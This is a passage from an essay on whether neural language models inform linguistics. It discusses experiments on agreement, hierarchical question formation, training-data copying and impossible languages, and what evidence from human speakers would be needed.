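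The objection is right that no probability cut-off separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, but a tester can compare two sentences that differ only in grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, describe a 2016 experiment of this kind, in which Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall and 82% of the time with as many as four distracting nouns in between. People also do worse as distractors accumulate. (The network is now a historical one, and it had training for this specific task.)

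In a different reply, Portelance and Jasbi distinguish the probability of a string from the probability of deriving it with a grammar. They argue that a network could represent the second even if nobody yet knows how to extract it. Some networks, called grammar induction models, learn explicit production rules with probabilities, so researchers can read the grammar directly. These models are good evidence that neural networks and generative grammars are compatible. But their designers built in the format of the rules, so the models are not evidence that a chatbot contains a grammar.

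Kodner and colleagues also object that language models don't explain what speakers know. Müller supports this with a thought experiment. If engineers built a perfect replica of someone's brain, it would speak as well as that person does, but linguists would have no new theory of language. This seems a good reply to the claim that a model *is* a theory, but it doesn't answer the argument about learning, because a system can be evidence about what learning requires without being a theory of it.

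### Learning from strings

Futrell and Mahowald took a milder position than Piantadosi. They argued in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) that language models can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on the article, along with a response from Futrell and Mahowald.

Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) were among the harshest critics. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, they argue that the models are useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data in the form of strings of words. They think human language depends on a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures.

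Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings may still represent more than strings. People learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical, as a probabilistic context-free grammar is. The argument they are answering has the same gap as Veres's, since a network may have rules even if nobody supplied them.

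Their best example concerns turning statements into questions:

```
Statement:           The dog that can bark will run.
Hierarchical rule:   Will the dog that can bark run?
Linear rule:         Can the dog that bark will run?
```

To turn an English statement into a question, the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both give the right question for "The dog will run". In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to form questions learned a linear rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different and more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the hierarchical rule. So learning from strings alone didn't cause the earlier failure.

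Futrell and Mahowald think current models represent hierarchical structure, and their main evidence comes from experiments that change the models' internal activations. They concede that the models' parses can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

They also agree with McCoy that language models are compatible with generative theories. But they think the models' success should raise our confidence in the rival connectionist tradition, because that tradition produced the models. A connectionist from the 1980s could look at a modern model and say "I knew it could work!", as they put it, whereas a generative linguist could not.

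That is a fair judgment of which tradition had the more productive methods, but it doesn't settle what the resulting networks contain. If training turned out to produce the structures that generative linguists had proposed, Futrell and Mahowald would call it a striking victory for generative linguistics. Networks would then not be an example of mastering English without rules, and there would be no reason to lower the 20-to-1 odds in favour of rules.

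### "Corpus models" and the novelty of their English

Veres would rather call language models "corpus models", after the corpus, or collection of texts, they learn from. He points out that a model's biases come from its corpus, and that it would be odd to call English itself biased.

He also objects to how developers choose the texts. Some filter web pages by how much they resemble Wikipedia, which they regard as high quality because people edit it. Yet some advocates of statistical models reject the linguist's distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and say that linguistics should study what people actually write. Veres suspects them of "smuggling grammaticality in by the back door". This is a good point, because if developers discard badly formed text, they deserve some of the credit when a model writes well-formed text.

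The new name is less persuasive as a claim about what the models represent. Ladyman and Nefdt answer that a corpus is a sample of everything people write and say, so a model that also predicts text from outside its corpus is to that extent a model of the larger whole. Cosmologists likewise build statistical models of telescope data and use them to study the universe. Developers also train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, so the corpus isn't their only source of learning. (Ladyman and Nefdt set aside Veres's argument about Python, which they describe as concerning the code that engineers use to build networks. It concerns the code that networks write.)

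They add that a scientific model can predict well while getting the mechanism wrong. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system still predicted the planets' positions accurately. On this view, a language model can work differently from a speaker and still capture regularities that hold beyond the sentences anyone has collected. Grindrod similarly treats language models as models of a public language, the English that a community shares, rather than of any speaker's mind.

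A corpus model in the narrowest sense would only repeat its corpus. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (released in 2021, published in 2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues measured how much four models did this. They gave three of the models 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had each model continue every prompt for 1,000 words, and searched the 103 million words of training text for sequences from the output. For the fourth model, GPT-2, both the training data and the prompts came from web pages. For comparison, they also searched for sequences from the human-written text that followed each prompt in the original source.

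| Sequence (Wikipedia models) | New in human text | New in models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 6% | 2–3% |
| Three words | 31% | 17–22% |

The models' text was less novel than human text over short sequences of words, but more novel over sequences of more than six words. In one model's output, 83% of sentences had a syntactic structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words such as "IKEA-ness", but it occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words from its training data.

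The results depend on the sampling method. These figures come from sampling from only the 40 most likely words at each step. When the researchers sampled from the models' full distributions, short sequences were new more often than in human text, but the writing got worse. New text is evidence that a model has learned an abstract rule only if the text is also well formed, since random strings of words are nearly always new.

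These models date from 2019 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The figures show that even early models weren't mainly copying sentences, but not that the models had a grammar, because a model can combine familiar fragments into a sentence whose overall structure is new.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

Veres calls networks "universal mimics". If this were literally true, they should learn any language about equally well, including ones people can't learn. Chomsky held that universal grammar prevents people from learning some languages. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) quotes the linguist Andrea Moro's definition of an impossible language as one whose rules can depend on a word's fixed position in the sequence. In such a language, "not" might always have to be the fourth word.

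In *Mission*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) altered English texts to create impossible languages and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions. In a second experiment, models trained on possible languages assigned lower probability to ungrammatical constructions than models trained on languages whose agreement rules involved counting.

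Researchers dispute the size of these differences. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) say that only two impossible languages were clearly harder than English and that the models learned several others almost as easily. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the experiments, answer that every impossible version was harder. Both descriptions can be true, since a language can be only slightly harder.

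Later results are mixed too. *Anything Goes?* (2025) cites experiments in English and Japanese in which models distinguished possible from impossible languages. Bolhuis and colleagues cite studies by Luo and colleagues and by Ziv and colleagues in which models did not distinguish English from English written backwards. They also repeat Bowers's complaint that the hardest language in the GPT-2 experiments had no structure and so wasn't really a language.

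Prediction scores alone can mislead because some languages are less predictable than others for any learner. Reversing every string leaves its probability unchanged, so the lowest possible loss stays the same. For the fair-coin source, it is 2 bits per string whether the strings look like aabb or bbaa. English and backward English also share the same lowest possible loss, so a good enough learner would eventually score equally on both, whatever its biases. Random shuffling can raise the lowest possible loss. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling them can add up to 22 bits per sentence that no learner could predict. A high loss on shuffled text is therefore poor evidence that the text is hard for a model to learn. A better test would compare languages with the same lowest possible loss and measure how much data a model needs to learn each one.

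The critics also set a standard that a learner with built-in grammatical constraints could fail. McCoy reports that his network with the syllable theory built in could still learn languages that are impossible under the theory, though it needed far more data. People may not meet the standard either. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

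*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes refining the networks until they better separate possible languages from impossible ones, then using them to form hypotheses about people. This is sensible as long as researchers test those hypotheses on people, because a network adjusted to match linguists' current list of impossible languages isn't independent evidence for that list.

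### Evidence from speakers

A network and a speaker could produce the same English in different ways. Philip Resnik, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, compares the two to sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Deciding whether English speakers have a grammar therefore requires evidence from speakers.

Speakers' judgements about meaning are one source of evidence. Portelance and Jasbi use the phrase "pancakes or bacon and eggs", which can mean a choice between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, or eggs with either pancakes or bacon. A grammar that groups words into phrases gives it two structures, while one that only adds each word to the last gives it one. If speakers hear both meanings, that is evidence for grouping, which the string alone can't provide. Asking them to explain the grouping would be a poor test. Lupyan (2025),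 in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

If children learned the linear rule for questions, they should sometimes say things like "Can the dog that bark will run?", but Ladyman and Nefdt report that young children don't make the mistakes we would expect from linear rules. To find out whether this requires an innate constraint, researchers would need a record of what particular children heard before they could form such questions, and could then train networks on it. If a network made the linear mistake, that would suggest the children had some bias or information that it lacked. If it avoided the mistake, the case for an innate constraint would be weaker, but the children might still have learned a rule.

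Finding the mechanism requires measuring speakers as they use language. Müller lists eye movements while people listen to sentences, brain activity, and the effects of brain damage. Evans's test would be to check whether a patient with brain damage loses one construction from all sentences at once.

Bolhuis and colleagues cite evidence that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, is inhibited only for impossible languages. If so, people might learn possible and impossible rules equally well but by different means, and their scores wouldn't show the difference. A good way to test this would be to teach the same people both kinds of rule, match the rules for predictability and for how well people had learned them, and then see whether the difference in brain activity remained.
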